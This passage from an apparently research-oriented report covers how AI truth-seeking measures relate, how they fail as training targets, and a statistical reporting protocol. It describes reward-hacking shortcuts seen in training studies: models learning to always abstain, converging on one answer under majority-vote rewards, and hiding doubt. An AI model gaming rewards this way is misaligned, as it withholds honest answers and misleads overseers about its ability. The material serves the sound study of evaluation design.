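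Even those 30 points are weak evidence about the model's judgement. The rule accepts a correction if the system's confidence in its own belief is below 0.75 or if a document supports the correction. The documents covered 34 of the 60 countries, and only one was out of date, so they usually supported the truth. As Cochinescu acknowledges, a different collection of documents would have produced a different gap.

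### Transfer between measures

If these measures reflected a single ability, training an agent to do better on one should improve the others. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, tested this. It describes truth-seeking as the ability to challenge one's own beliefs through reasoning and lists seven ways to fail at it.

| Failure | How the study measured it |
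|---|---|
| Hiding confusion | A language model judge |
| Avoiding unpopular conclusions | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether earlier beliefs predict the direction of updates |
| Sycophancy in reasoning | Whether reasoning gets worse after the user backs a false answer |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the agent's other answers |
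| Claims too vague to test | Whether the answer helps another model predict facts found elsewhere |

The last measure failed because it was unrelated to the models' general quality and different predicting models gave inconsistent results for it. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.6.

The researchers then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, training had no benefit or made the other measure worse. Only two combinations showed a clear and consistent benefit. On conceptual questions, training for consistency reduced hidden confusion, and on forecasting questions, training for accuracy improved consistency. In both cases, the training and the test used the same kind of question. Across different system prompts, accuracy at forecasting was also unrelated to accuracy at judging academic papers.

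These results suggest that no single measure can replace the rest, but they are weaker evidence that the abilities themselves are separate, because noisy measures can hide a real connection. If repeating each of two tests gives scores that correlate at only 0.6, the tests will correlate at about 0.6 even if they measure the same thing. In the comparison of prompts, average Brier scores for forecasting also ranged only from 0.215 to 0.235, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The study gives no error margins for its transfer results and is presented as preliminary.

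It also contains an exception, in which training with one reward greatly improved the model's results on other measures and other kinds of question, apparently by teaching it to reason for longer. This reward gave the model credit for mentioning the considerations in a human-written answer, without penalising it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. Training on the Brier score improved the calibration and resolution of forecasts and made the model less inclined to avoid unpopular conclusions. But applying the two kinds of training one after the other worked poorly.

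Damani and colleagues found a connection between calibration and coherence. Their model, trained with a reward for correct answers and a Brier penalty, less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers when it attempted the same question several times. This agrees with the result that training on forecasting accuracy improved consistency. At most one of several contradictory answers can be correct, so a model that assigns accurate probabilities is less likely to give high confidence to more than one.

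### Measures as training targets

A measure that works well as a test can stop working once developers train an agent to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Each of the five agents represents a shortcut that an agent could learn for satisfying some of the measures. Training experiments have now produced several of these shortcuts.

Rewarding a model for calibration can reduce its accuracy. When Tan and colleagues rewarded a small model only for its Brier score, it got almost every answer wrong. When they rewarded correct answers and added a full logarithmic penalty, it still got many fewer answers right than with ordinary training. With a penalty about a fifth as large, its accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

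Penalties for wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues recommend for evaluation, can produce the agent that always says "unknown". Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, examine what happens when developers use the same scores for training. With the 100 boxes and a penalty of 9, the possible totals are

name a colour for every box: 76.5 − 9 × 23.5 = −135

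name a colour only for the readable boxes: 56.5 − 9 × 3.5 = 25

always say "unknown": 0

The best policy earns 25, but an agent that starts by answering everything may never find it. The agent learns from its losses to answer less often, and if the same parameters control this decision for every box, it also becomes less willing to answer where it has good evidence. If p is its probability of answering, the reward's influence on the decision is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.50 but only 0.001 when p is 0.001, because an agent that rarely answers has few chances to learn that answering would have been rewarded. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor. The agent therefore gets stuck with p near zero, while the rise in its average reward from −135 to 0 looks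 like progress.

They demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions. On 500 questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. The probability stayed at 1.000 in a control run without the rewards for difficult questions. A larger model's probability of answering also collapsed, but it started answering again after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had chosen the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lose points, and the collapse doesn't occur without that condition.

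Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and give a confidence for each answer. The reward combines a proper score with credit for correct answers, and the developer applies a confidence threshold only once the model is in use. In three runs, the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a confidence expressed in words would work as well.

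Training for consistency can produce an agent that gives the same answer to everything. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for agreeing with the majority of their own attempts. Models specialised in mathematics improved on mathematics and science questions. A general model improved on science questions until about 500 steps, then collapsed as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding models for their own certainty made performance collapse in every setting. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case. A model's agreement with itself rose faster under majority voting than under training on the true answers, but its accuracy did not improve.

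A majority vote can be a good target if a model is right more often than not, because the majority answer is then usually correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when such votes can replace checked answers. The danger is that the reward is just as high when the majority is wrong.

Human ratings may create another shortcut. Parris (2026) suggests in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* that models learn to hide doubt because a single rating combines raters' dislike of false answers with their dislike of hesitant ones, but reports no experiments.

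Keeping some measures out of training is a partial safeguard. The software described in *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* can conveniently use the same measures for training and evaluation. But once a developer has trained on a measure, a better score on it no longer shows whether the agent has improved or found a shortcut. Measures left out of training are better evidence, unless the same shortcut also improves their scores. For example, if a model stopped answering, its accuracy on known states would drop immediately, but its contradiction count would not rise.

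### A reporting protocol

The following rules would prevent most of the misunderstandings described so far.

1. **Fix the rules in advance.** These include the prior, the thresholds for certainty and support, the scoring of abstentions and any pass marks. If a confidence threshold has to come from data, use separate questions to choose it. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), for example, takes the lowest confidence at which no more than 5% of the accepted answers to a set of tuning questions are wrong. If a rule turns out to be faulty, report the results under both the old rule and the new one, as Cochinescu did.
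2. **Give every denominator.** "33 events" could mean 33 in 39 answers or 33 in 512 responses. If calibration error covers only the questions that an agent answered, report how many it answered, because an agent can improve the figure by declining the hard ones.
3. **Separate the results by evidence.** At a minimum, report known and unknown states separately, with the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each. For corrections, separate those that contradict a belief from those that supply a new one.
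4. **Report changes as well as final answers.** Include at least one update that the evidence warrants and one remark that should change nothing.
5. **List the training targets.** State which measures, or close relatives of them, the developer used as rewards.
6. **Count facts, not just answers, when calculating error margins.** Repeated questions about the same fact are not independent tests.

The last rule needs some explanation because it can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an evaluator asks 20 questions about each of 60 facts and gets 1,200 answers. If the model has one of the facts wrong, it will probably get many of the 20 questions wrong. The design effect, a standard correction that *GYROval* (2026) describes, measures how much information this repetition removes:

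design effect = 1 + ρ × (answers per fact − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between answers about the same fact. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7. The 1,200 answers then contain only as much information as 1,200 / 6.7 ≈ 179 independent ones, and the correct error margin is √6.7 ≈ 2.6 times the usual one.

Corrections of this size are common. In simulations, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that the correct standard errors were 1.4 to 2.1 times the usual ones, depending on how similar the related questions were. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free program for these calculations, cites cases where the ratio was above three.

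An evaluator can get suitable margins of error for any of the measures by resampling. The evaluator draws 60 facts at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers about each fact together, and recalculates the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Reworded versions of a question also belong together. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests agents on 600 requests written from 60 originals and treats all versions of an original as one group. About 50 groups is a common minimum, because the margins tend to be too narrow with fewer.

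Official guidance is moving in the same direction. A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests of language models and agents. Executive Gov reports that it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the same institute by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends statistical models that also estimate how difficult each question is.

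Cochinescu's results show how much the choice of unit matters. Each interval below is for the AUROC of the system's wording.

| Confidence signal | AUROC | Interval by conversation | Interval by fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | 0.66 | 0.60 to 0.73 | 0.45 to 0.89 |
| Token probabilities | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.57 |

When Cochinescu resampled conversations, one signal was clearly better than chance and the other clearly worse. But the 120 conversations all used the same 60 facts, and when Cochinescu resampled facts, both intervals included chance (0.50). More conversations about the same facts would not solve this. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, answers about 60 facts contain at most as much information as 60 / 0.3 = 200 independent answers, however many questions the evaluator asks.
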